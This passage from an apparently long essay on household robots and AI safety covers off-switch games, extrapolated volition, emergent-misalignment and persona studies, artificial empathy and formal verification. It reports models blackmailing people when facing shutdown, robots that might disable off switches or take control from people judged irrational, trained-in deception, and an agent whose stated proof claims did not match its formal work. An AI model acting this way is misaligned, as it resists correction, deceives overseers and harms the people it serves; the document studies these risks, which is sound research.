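| One time in three | 4 | 4 |
| Half the time | 2 | 4 |

Once she is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot serves her better by not asking. This limit depends on how confident the robot is. If it becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it should stop asking if she is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time. If it is certain that the plan is good, any chance that she is wrong is a reason to go ahead without asking her.

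A constant error rate slightly underrates the grandmother, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this too. If she wrongly stops a good plan 27% of the time but wrongly allows the dangerous one only 12% of the time, asking is worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, and called the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

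A robot that is unsure what we want therefore has a reason to let us stop it, but that reason gets weaker if the robot also thinks we judge badly. Sometimes it should get weaker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. The danger is that a robot may see adults in the same way. It could read the studies of choice blindness and conclude that the family rarely know what they have chosen. That would be a poor inference, since someone who misses a swapped photograph may still notice that plant pots are blocking the fire door.

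A better estimate is hard to get because, to count the grandmother's mistakes, the robot has to compare her decisions with what she really wants, and behaviour alone can't reveal that. If it assumed that her son chooses the opposite of what he wants, it would take his order to stop as a sign that it should carry on. So the robot's willingness to let people switch it off depends on the same uncheckable assumptions as its beliefs about the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this reasoning that a robot which best served people's preferences would take control away from people who were irrational.

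Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what the grandmother wants can't pick a plan worth showing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

The game is also very simple. It consists of one decision, and the robot can learn more only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other ways to learn, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the robot don't see everything. Then even a sensible person may give the wrong order, for instance by switching off a robot that has just detected a gas leak she can't smell.

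The most important assumption for a volitional robot is that it wants what is best for the person. A robot whose final goal is healthy plants has no such reason to defer, however unsure it is about the grandmother's wishes, because it learns little about the plants from her order to stop. Designers could instead give an order to stop priority over everything else, as the most successful instructions did in the shutdown experiments. The robot would then sometimes stop when it should have continued, but it wouldn't need to assess her judgment.

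### What we would want if we knew more

If people's choices and answers are unreliable, a machine could try to work out what they would want under better conditions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for a superintelligent machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

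In other cases, supplying a missing fact is not enough to work out a person's volition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. The son's cake is a milder case. If he wishes he didn't want it, his volition may be to leave it in the fridge.

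Yudkowsky's machine would predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish among 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Where it couldn't predict what people would want, it would leave the options open for them to decide.

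Yudkowsky didn't intend people to treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting each other's deeper wishes and too ready to interfere for someone's own good. A household robot should probably do the same. Otherwise it could keep the grandmother's shoes hidden indefinitely because it believes a wiser version of her would stay at home.

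The main objection is that people's considered wishes may not agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the proposal's chief problems, along with the great difficulty of building such a machine. Two people can learn the same facts and still disagree about whether freedom matters more than safety. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she heard first, much as people describe their values differently when survey questions are in a different order.

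Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He called this unpredictability "spread" and accepted that enough of it would defeat the proposal, in which case the machine should shut itself down safely instead of guessing. He expected people to agree most where the need was most obvious. That seems plausible for preventing human extinction or a plague of resistant bacteria, so the method might be better at protecting the species than at settling how to care for one grandmother. But the robot can't always leave the options open. If the family disagree about whether she may go out alone, it still has to decide whether to bring her shoes when she asks for them.

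Agreement could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to care about fairness, and that the other 80% would agree to exclude them. He refuses to write in a list of rights to prevent this, because he expects that he would get some of them wrong and doesn't think programmers should decide for everyone else. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the machine starts and answer yes or no, but the judge would be a person with an unknown error rate.

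## Would a robot with a mind modelled on ours be benign?

A robot with a mind like ours might not need to work out human values by observing people, because it would already have them. It would understand, much as a neighbour would, why the grandmother wants her shoes. Engineers could try to make such a robot by training it on what people have written, or by giving it something like human feelings. If either method worked perfectly, the robot would be about as decent as people are, so whether we could assume it was benign would depend on how decent people are.

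### The human record

Most people never kill anyone. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, gives a worldwide rate of 5.1 intentional homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. At the 2024 rate, about one person in 280 would kill someone over a 70-year life, if each killing had a different killer. The rate is equivalent to one killing for every 170 million hours of human life. That would be an impressive safety record for a machine, though ten million robots that killed as often as people do would still kill about 510 people a year.

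Homicide rates vary widely around the average. The rate is 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, where gangs and organised crime are strongest. Even within Eastern Europe, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found that Russia's rate in 2021 was 15 times Czechia's. Russians and Czechs presumably don't differ that much by nature, so most of the gap must come from circumstances. A robot with a human mind would have no fixed rate of violence either. Living with a family wouldn't make it safe, since partners and relatives commit almost 60% of the intentional killings of women.

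Homicide rates change slowly, so this year's rate is a fairly good guide to next year's. Mass violence is harder to predict. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, or roughly 3 per 100,000. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of massacres reported after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The UN report, which covers documented civilian deaths in 20 of the deadliest conflicts, shows a 23% fall in the same year, so the trend depends on the source. Human nature didn't change in those twelve months. Presumably the change was in who had power over whom, and a powerful robot would change that too.

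### Hot tempers and cold plans

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham divides human aggression into two kinds. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to a threat, such as punching someone who shoves you in a bar. Proactive aggression is planned to gain a reward, as in a robbery. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) reports that people fight members of their own group 100 to 1,000 times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do. But mobile hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees die in fights between groups at broadly similar rates.

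Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette in 2019 that natural selection can change reactive and planned aggression independently, because they depend on different brain circuits. Breeders can produce rats with little reactive aggression and a lot of planned aggression, and he thinks evolution produced the same combination in humans. *Honor in the Wild* attributes this combination partly to self-control, which helps a person hold back a punch and also wait for a better moment to attack.

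If planned aggression is separate from temper in a mind like ours, a robot's calm temper is weak evidence about what it might plan. According to Wrangham's paper, the relationship between the two, if there is one, is unknown. A family would probably judge the robot by its temper anyway, and start to trust it if it stayed calm when the dog dug up its plants and the son shouted at it.

### What held the strongest in check

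In most primate groups where several males live together, the male who wins the fights dominates the others and has the most offspring. Wrangham reviews nine proposed explanations for why this pattern ended among our ancestors, including women choosing gentler men, cooperative child-rearing and better self-control. He finds that most don't explain what stopped a bully who ignored everyone's preferences. His own answer is that language allowed weaker men to conspire to kill such a bully. Among mobile hunter-gatherers, coalitions of men still suppress would-be despots, and execute them when milder measures fail. The theory is hard to test, partly because nobody knows when language became good enough for such plots.

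If Wrangham is even partly right, people became gentler because no individual was strong enough to defy everyone else. A robot with a human mind and a much stronger body, or with many bodies under its control, might not need to fear a coalition of people. We can therefore infer little about how it would behave from the homicide rate among people, who are vulnerable when asleep and can be imprisoned.

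The closest existing parallel may be our treatment of other species. People poison termites without much thought but, as Kornai observes, treat cruelty to higher animals as a crime and a sign of illness. People can also wipe out whole species by accident. A robot modelled on us might find us familiar, and we could talk to it, as termites cannot talk to us. But even if it treated us as well as good owners treat their pets, it would decide where we lived and whether we had children.

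### Raising one child and making ten million copies

Kornai concludes that releasing a human-like machine would be at least as risky as raising another human being. People accept that risk whenever they have a child, but he presents it as a minimum, so the machine could be riskier. He also bases the minimum on exceptional people, so it allows for a new dictator as well as another Gandhi.

Comparing robots with children is misleading because robots' minds can be copied. If each child has a one-in-280 chance of becoming a killer, as the world homicide rate implies, about 35,700 of ten million children raised separately would become killers. The total would rarely fall outside the range of 35,300 to 36,100, so governments can plan police forces and prisons for it.

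Now suppose a company raises one robot with the same odds and copies its mind ten million times. There is one chance in 280 that all of the robots are killers, and otherwise none are. The average number of killers is the same, but no police force could cope with ten million at once. Real copies would diverge as they learned from different families, so the result would probably lie between these extremes. The company could also examine the first robot before copying it, which would help if the examination were reliable.

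A robot with a mind modelled on ours could be more dangerous than a person if it had more power. Children learn restraint over many years, starting when they are too weak to do much damage and adults can still pick them up. A robot may have its full strength on its first day. A would-be dictator also depends on people who may refuse his orders, whereas a robot that could give orders to its own copies might not face refusal.

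### One model, many characters

Nobody can copy a human mind, but language models already roughly approximate one. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To continue a nurse's letter or a villain's speech, the model has to learn how each kind of person talks and what they are likely to do next. The developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, but it can still play the other characters.

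Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes research at the University of Southern California on how easily chatbots adopt psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative characters. They needed only a little prompting, and often became darker than the researcher, Roshni Lulla, had asked them to be. When she prompted them to be extremely kind, they became roughly neutral.

A model can also change character when nobody asks it to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, which the users in the examples hadn't requested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It affected 20% of the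 answers to eight selected questions and 6% of the answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the fairer estimate, because a selected set may favour questions that bring out the effect.

According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not change in this way. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it. The most likely explanation is that the training pushed the model towards a character who would secretly give a customer dangerous code, and that such a character tends to be hostile in other ways too.

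In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside the models. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns, and compared the patterns before and after the bad training. Several corresponded to misaligned characters. One, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

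Later experiments manipulated such patterns directly. The rates below come from different models and tests, so they aren't comparable with one another.

| What the researchers did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained a model on bad examples | 27.7% |
| Did the same, but removed the shared persona patterns during training | 0.0% |
| Added those patterns to a model with no bad training | Up to 45.4% |
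| Strengthened single patterns in other well-behaved models | Up to 62% |

The first three results come from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which found that the patterns were in the model before the bad training began. The last comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), which also searched a million web documents for the origin of the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A model therefore seems to learn the villain character from stories and to become hostile after practice in answering as a villain.

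Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. They had models fill in questionnaires while playing various people. After harmful training, the answers became more all-or-nothing, and the same character answered less consistently when asked again. Both explanations could be true, because a hostile character may get stronger while the model loses the nuance that would have moderated it.

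The damage is often easy to repair. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so developers might avoid the problem by stopping the training earlier. However, somebody has to notice the problem, and a single score may not show what is wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compared eight models across thirteen sets of bad training data, warns that two models with the same rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways, for example if one is rude to the family and the other lies to them.

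These experiments measured written answers, and most answers stayed acceptable even after the bad training. But a robot running on such a model would also act. Suppose a company trains its household robots to hide small breakages so that customers complain less. The robots might learn only to hide broken cups, or they might become generally deceitful. A volitional robot that learns from experience could even train itself this way if it found that hiding breakages kept the family happy.

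A plumber who does shoddy work doesn't normally start praising dictators as well, because people's characters are fairly stable. Models seem to have learned human characters without all of that stability, so a robot trained on our writing could be less safe than a person in this respect.

### Is blackmail a malfunction?

The models that blackmailed people in simulated companies had not gone through bad training of this kind. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that the blackmail was within the range of behaviour that models learn from people. They rely on Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with each other in four basic ways: sharing within a group, deferring to authority, taking equal turns and trading at a price. In their view, blackmail combines authority with trade, because the blackmailer can impose terms and demands something in return for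 silence. They place it at the far end of a range that includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from monopolies.

Most human text shows people cooperating, so a model trained on it is normally helpful, and training on people's feedback strengthens this tendency. But Sornette and colleagues say that such training doesn't remove what the model has learned about coercion. A model that has damaging information about an opponent and faces shutdown may use that information for coercion, as people with such leverage often have. The researchers expect the danger to grow with speed and power, because these weaken the institutions and inhibitions that usually limit coercion.

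This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict how often a model will choose blackmail. It also understates how differently people treat hard bargaining, which they may admire, and blackmail, which law and fiction mostly condemn. A model can learn that condemnation too. Still, the explanation fits the human record, in which people are mostly decent in ordinary life but much less so when they hold all the power. A robot that learned its decency from us might also have learned to behave worse when it holds all the power.

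### Building in empathy

Some researchers want to give robots the feelings that restrain people. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that existing work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour by teaching machines to recognise emotions and perform sympathy. They propose making robots vulnerable themselves, so that they have a basis for caring about harm to others. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist in the group, told Crable that an empathic machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

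The proposal relies on a distinction between parts of empathy. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, Nerantzi (2025) lists three: knowing what someone feels, sharing the feeling and wanting to help. She cites studies in which psychopaths failed to distinguish rules that protect people, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not talking in class. This suggests that feelings help people see why harm matters, though it doesn't show that an artificial substitute would do the same for a robot.

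Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of the idea in a simulation based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes pass food to each other through a mesh. One simulated agent had food, and at each step it could eat or pass the food to a partner that could do nothing for itself. An agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and the run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps. The agent with the food learned by trial and error to keep its "drive", a measure of unmet need, as small as possible. In some versions, the partner's need was part of that drive:

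total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

| What the agent with the food had | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Only its own needs | Eat, and hardly ever share |
| A view of the partner's energy level | The same |
| The partner's need added to its own | Share often, without knowing when the partner was hungry |
| Both | Share more often when the partner was hungry |

Knowing that its partner was starving didn't affect whether an agent shared unless the partner's hunger also counted as the agent's own. This supports the claim that recognising emotions isn't enough. But the agent shared because its programmers had put concern for the partner into the formula, so the experiment doesn't show that such concern develops by itself in a vulnerable machine. The agents that looked after only their own needs were just as vulnerable and didn't share.

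The weight in the formula also matters. At 0.5, the agent cares half as much about its partner's need as about an equal need of its own. A household robot built this way might take the last working socket for its charger unless the grandmother needed it for her oxygen machine more than twice as badly. Engineers could choose a higher weight, but they would again be setting an arbitrary number, which is what makes rules about harm so difficult.

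In another version, the agent couldn't see its partner's energy directly. It learned how its own energy level produced its outward signals, then used this to interpret its partner's. In a small grid where the agent had to carry the food across, pairs lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps when it both inferred and shared its partner's need, compared with about 350 when it only inferred the need. The method worked because both agents expressed their needs in exactly the same way. A robot doesn't wince when its battery is low, so it would have trouble understanding the grandmother's pain by comparing it with its own condition.

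Even a robot that understood its owner might relieve its own discomfort at her suffering in the wrong way. It could stop looking at her, as people sometimes do with suffering they can't bear, or give her a sedative so that she no longer seemed distressed. Empathy is also stronger towards people one can see, so a robot that felt its owner's misery would be more tempted to fetch her needless antibiotics, whatever the harm to the species.

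Making a robot vulnerable has its own risks, because a robot that has to protect its own condition has something like the survival drive that machines otherwise lack, and its needs can conflict with ours. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050 because such machines might also suffer. It also describes proposals for conscious machines that would suffer little or not at all, perhaps with experiences like those of Buddhist meditation. But a machine that suffered very little might also lack the vulnerability that is supposed to make it care.

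A more basic problem is that nobody knows which parts of human nature restrain people from harming others. The candidates include empathy, guilt, self-control and fear of what other people will do. Choosing the wrong part could make a robot more dangerous, since self-control seems to have made people better at planned violence as well as less likely to lash out. Parts of the mind also have more than one function. Nerantzi describes Damasio's patient Elliot, who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He then struggled to choose a date for a doctor's appointment and took irrational risks, so his emotions had evidently been helping him make decisions unrelated to morality.

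The restraint on people may come from other people rather than from the individual mind. If Wrangham is right that coalitions of weaker people kept the strongest in check, engineers could copy every part of human nature into a robot without reproducing the social check that made human nature safe.

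## Can it be proved in advance that a robot will not harm people?

A family's neighbours couldn't restrain a robot stronger than all of them, so the family would want to know before delivery that it can't hurt anyone. Engineers can already prove such things about some machines, for example that railway control software will never send two trains onto the same stretch of track at the same time, under any timetable, including those nobody has tried. With a similar proof for a robot, we wouldn't need to settle whether it has a will of its own, shares our values or is as decent as we are.

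### What such a proof contains

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the household robot's arm never hits the grandmother. The robot brakes the arm as soon as she comes within half a metre of it. The arm moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to stop, and she walks at up to 1.5 metres per second. While the arm is stopping, it travels at most 10 centimetres and she travels at most 30. The arm therefore stops at least 10 centimetres from her and never touches her while moving.

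The proof is valid, but it depends on descriptions of the robot and its surroundings and on a definition of harm. If the brakes wear out and the arm needs half a second to stop, the description of the robot is wrong. If she trips and falls towards the arm at three metres per second, the description of the surroundings is wrong. And if the arm drops a kettle on her foot, she is hurt even though the proof still holds, because the engineer defined harm as contact with a moving arm.

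*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls the description of the surroundings a world model and the statement of what is acceptable a safety specification. A verifier checks that the machine meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the machine violates it.

### No program can check every robot

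*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that nobody can write a program that determines, for every robot, from its software, whether it would harm people.

One argument on this question relies on a result from the 1930s about the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will finish, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was that it would finish, and finish if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

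The argument about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a harm-checker exists. Given any program and input, it always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any calculation at all, such as a search through the whole numbers for one with some rare property. The calculation harms nobody, and it may or may not ever finish.
3. Write a program that makes a robot carry out this calculation and then, if it finishes, push a bookcase onto the lodger.
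4. This program harms the lodger if the calculation finishes, and harms nobody if it doesn't.
5. So the harm-checker's report on the program would also reveal whether the calculation finishes.
6. This would work for every calculation, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the harm-checker can't exist.

Making the checker faster or more intelligent wouldn't help. The problem also extends to properties other than harm. By Rice's theorem, a related result, no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't.

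### Particular robots can still pass

This result rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program anyone could write, but it doesn't show that any particular robot is impossible to check. Génova and colleagues read too much into it when they cite it to argue that a robot can't reliably foresee whether it will do harm. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI is impossible to contain, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

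Rice's theorem also means that no program can decide, for every program, whether it adds numbers correctly, yet engineers can prove that a particular one does. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method that extracted ordinary code for addition from a neural network that nobody could read. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just the ones used in training. The talk presents this as a toy example, and a network that directs a robot is vastly more complicated.

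Alfonseca and colleagues gave the example of tiny abstract computers with only five working states, which mathematicians study to find out how long each can run before it stops. In 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 of them would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every case with a computer-checked proof, so the example is less discouraging than it looked, although the general problem is still undecidable.

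An engineer can also avoid the theorem's limit by letting the checker answer "don't know". If it gives that answer in the hard cases, it can be right every time it reports that a robot is safe. The factory would sell only the robots that pass. It would reject the robot with the bookcase, and probably some harmless robots too, but designers can write a robot's software so that it passes the check.

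Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, including some used in train scheduling. They say it can't help with a superintelligent machine, because such a machine would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the robot's mind can compute anything, but its commands reach the motors only through a small, separate controller that cuts the power when the arm presses too hard. An engineer could prove that the controller works for every possible command without knowing anything about the robot's mind. The limit would hold whatever the robot wanted, unless it found a way to remove the controller.

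### Proving that a robot chooses well

A limit on force protects people from only a few kinds of harm, so some researchers have also tried to verify the robot's choices. In 2016 Louise Dennis and colleagues built a software agent that ranked its available plans by an ethical policy people had given it. They then used a model checker, a program that checks every situation in a model, to prove that the agent always chose the most ethical plan, as far as it knew. Dennis had also helped to verify the decision rule of the small robot that tried to keep others away from a hole.

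Model checking rules out some real faults, such as a coding mistake that makes the agent prefer a worse plan in one unusual combination of circumstances. But checking quickly gets harder as the model gets more detailed. An agent with ten yes-or-no beliefs can be in 1,024 states of belief, and one with 300 can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers can often treat many states as one, but engineers still have to leave most of what goes on in a flat out of the model.

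The words "as far as it knew" matter even more. If the household robot mistakes the fire door for a wall, stacking plant pots against it may well be the most ethical plan it knows of. The proof also takes the ethical policy as given and applies only to the agent as the researchers wrote it, so a robot with a will of its own that revised its policy would need a new proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the physical world

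Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs to very capable AI. Their approach doesn't depend on how developers made the AI or on whether anyone can understand it. The AI might propose a plan together with evidence that the plan is safe, and a simpler program, sometimes called a gatekeeper, would allow the plan only if it verified the evidence. This suits a robot with a will of its own rather well, because nobody has to know what it wants. Checking a plan can also be much easier than finding one.

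The proof then depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe options ranging from the weakest, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to the strongest, a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. For human behaviour, they suggest allowing for a set of possible actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The proof about the arm did this by assuming only that the grandmother walks no faster than 1.5 metres per second. But the more actions the engineer allows for, the less the robot can do. If the robot must rule out poisoning and the grandmother might drink anything left within reach, it can't leave the washing-up liquid by the sink.

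Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world well enough for the proofs to hold there. The difficulty is greatest when harm depends on the human body. For instance, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful a new molecule may be. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says that a proposal that depends on this kind of biology asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple bacterium. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a poison may take years to cause harm.

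Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification that someone has proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the household robot takes two steps a second and its world model has at most one chance in a million of being wrong at each. After a ten-hour day, or 72,000 steps, the proof still guarantees safety with a probability of about 93%. After 30 such days, that falls to about 12%. The proof then gives little assurance, though an accident is not necessarily likely, since most errors in the model would be harmless. For the proof to guarantee less than one serious injury in ten million hours, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in 70 billion.

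They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out elaborate plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is a reasonable point about a robot that plots, but it doesn't help with one that blocks the fire door by mistake. And a plotting robot needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a proof that it is safe has to rule out all of them.

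The best reply from supporters of such proofs is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one. But the guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true, so the family should ask about them before asking whether the proof is correct.

### What became of the programme by 2026

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

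In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it made less sense to pay a team to develop specialised models. The agency moved £18 million from that work into tools that help AI systems write and check proofs. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he is now an adviser. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, is focusing first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical equipment.

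Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from attack over the internet. That would be very useful, and an American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that verified software can be much harder to break into. But a computer can record every bit of the messages a firewall handles, which it can't do for the physical objects and people a household robot deals with. The change of direction fits the critics' view that proofs work best inside computers, but doesn't confirm it, because the agency gave the speed of AI progress as its reason and physical systems remain among the programme's longer-term goals.

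### One error in 10⁶⁴ operations

A proof about a robot also needs a standard of reliability. Kornai set an extreme standard for machines that could threaten humanity, allowing at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logic operations.

He began with a guideline that radioactive equipment should emit far less radiation than the natural background, so that it adds almost nothing to the existing danger. He estimated the background risk of extinction from the five great extinctions of the past half billion years, or roughly one every 10⁸ years. If the next one killed a billion people, that would average ten deaths a year, compared with about 500 from hornets, wasps and bees.

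Kornai then imagined a machine with its finger on a fatal button, and treated every logic error as a possible press. To allow for any future computer, he assumed that it could perform up to 10⁵⁶ operations a year, a limit he based on the Planck time, an extremely short interval from fundamental physics. To press the button less than once in 10⁸ years, it could make at most one error in

10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations

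Kornai's arithmetic is imprecise. One operation per Planck time is about 10⁵¹ a year, which would make the limit 10⁵⁹. At the speed he gives for ordinary processors, about 10¹⁷ operations a year, the limit would be 10²⁵. His case for relying on mathematics instead of physical locks holds with either figure, because the best physical measurements are accurate to only about one part in 10¹².

The standard is still unreasonable for engineers to adopt. Very few computer errors would press a button, and designers can build the system so that several independent parts must fail before anything terrible happens. A target stated per unit of time would be more useful. One extinction in 10⁸ years is about one in 900 billion hours, which is very strict but can at least be compared with other risks.

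Nobody could justify a figure like 10⁶⁴. Kornai himself counts three serious errors among at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, and infers that at least one paper in a million is wrong. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the engineer has misdescribed the robot or defined harm badly, the guarantee can't be much more reliable than that, even if its logic is perfect.

His calculation is still useful because it shows the danger of speed. A processor that performed a billion operations a second and made one error in a trillion would make an error about every 17 minutes. For a machine that fast, making a dangerous action impossible is safer than making errors rare.

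### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Kornai distrusted long proofs and wanted to rely on short ones that many people could check. Length was a serious obstacle at the time. Fifteen people, many working part-time, had just spent six years on a computer-checked proof of a single theorem about groups, which ran to about 170,000 lines. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof of a robot's safety could therefore be very long and still be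 practical to write and check.

Nobody has an agreed statement of what it means for a robot to be harmless, whereas mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis states. AI systems can go wrong when they have to write the statement as well as the proof. Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, using a small problem about how Isabelle, the proof checker that logicians used for Gewirth's argument, should print formulas without losing information. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 2,000 lines of formal definitions, theorems and proofs for $140, and Isabelle accepted every step.

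Human reviewers then compared the formal theorems with the ones the agent was supposed to prove. One theorem was about the labels an algorithm selected instead of the algorithm's output. The main results applied to an abstract setting, and the agent hadn't connected them to the algorithm. The agent corrected both problems. It had also claimed that its proof worked whatever order the algorithm followed, although the formal version fixed one order. The reviewers pointed this out repeatedly, but the mismatch is still in the final version. In an earlier draft on paper, the agent had worded another statement so that it was trivially true.

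Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a proof checker can't catch them because it has only the formal statement, not what people meant by it. A safety proof for a robot could easily have the same problem. The statement "Whenever the robot detects a person in its path, it stops" is true of a robot whose broken detector never detects anyone.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust will come to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For the household robot, an engineer might consider these:

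| Statement to prove | What the engineer must describe | A harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never presses harder than a set limit | The arm and its controller | Plant pots that block the fire door |
| The robot puts nothing down within a metre of the fire door | The flat and the robot's position in it | Pots that block the hallway |
| Nothing the robot does makes it harder to escape a fire | Fire, smoke and how frightened people move | A kettle within a child's reach |
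| The robot never harms a human being | Everything that can affect a person | None, if somebody could define it |

Engineers already prove statements like the top one, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe guarantees against collisions as routine. The family wants a proof of the bottom one, but it uses the same undefined words as Asimov's First Law, and a proof can't define them. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, since people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed. The grandmother without her shoes is such a case.

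One alternative is to require that the robot never do anything it believes to be harmful. An engineer would then need a reliable way to read the robot's beliefs, and a robot with mistaken beliefs could meet the requirement while hurting people. Another is to use a trained neural network to identify people and harm, and to prove that the robot avoids whatever the network labels as harmful. Even a valid proof would not protect someone under a blanket if the network failed to recognise them as a person.

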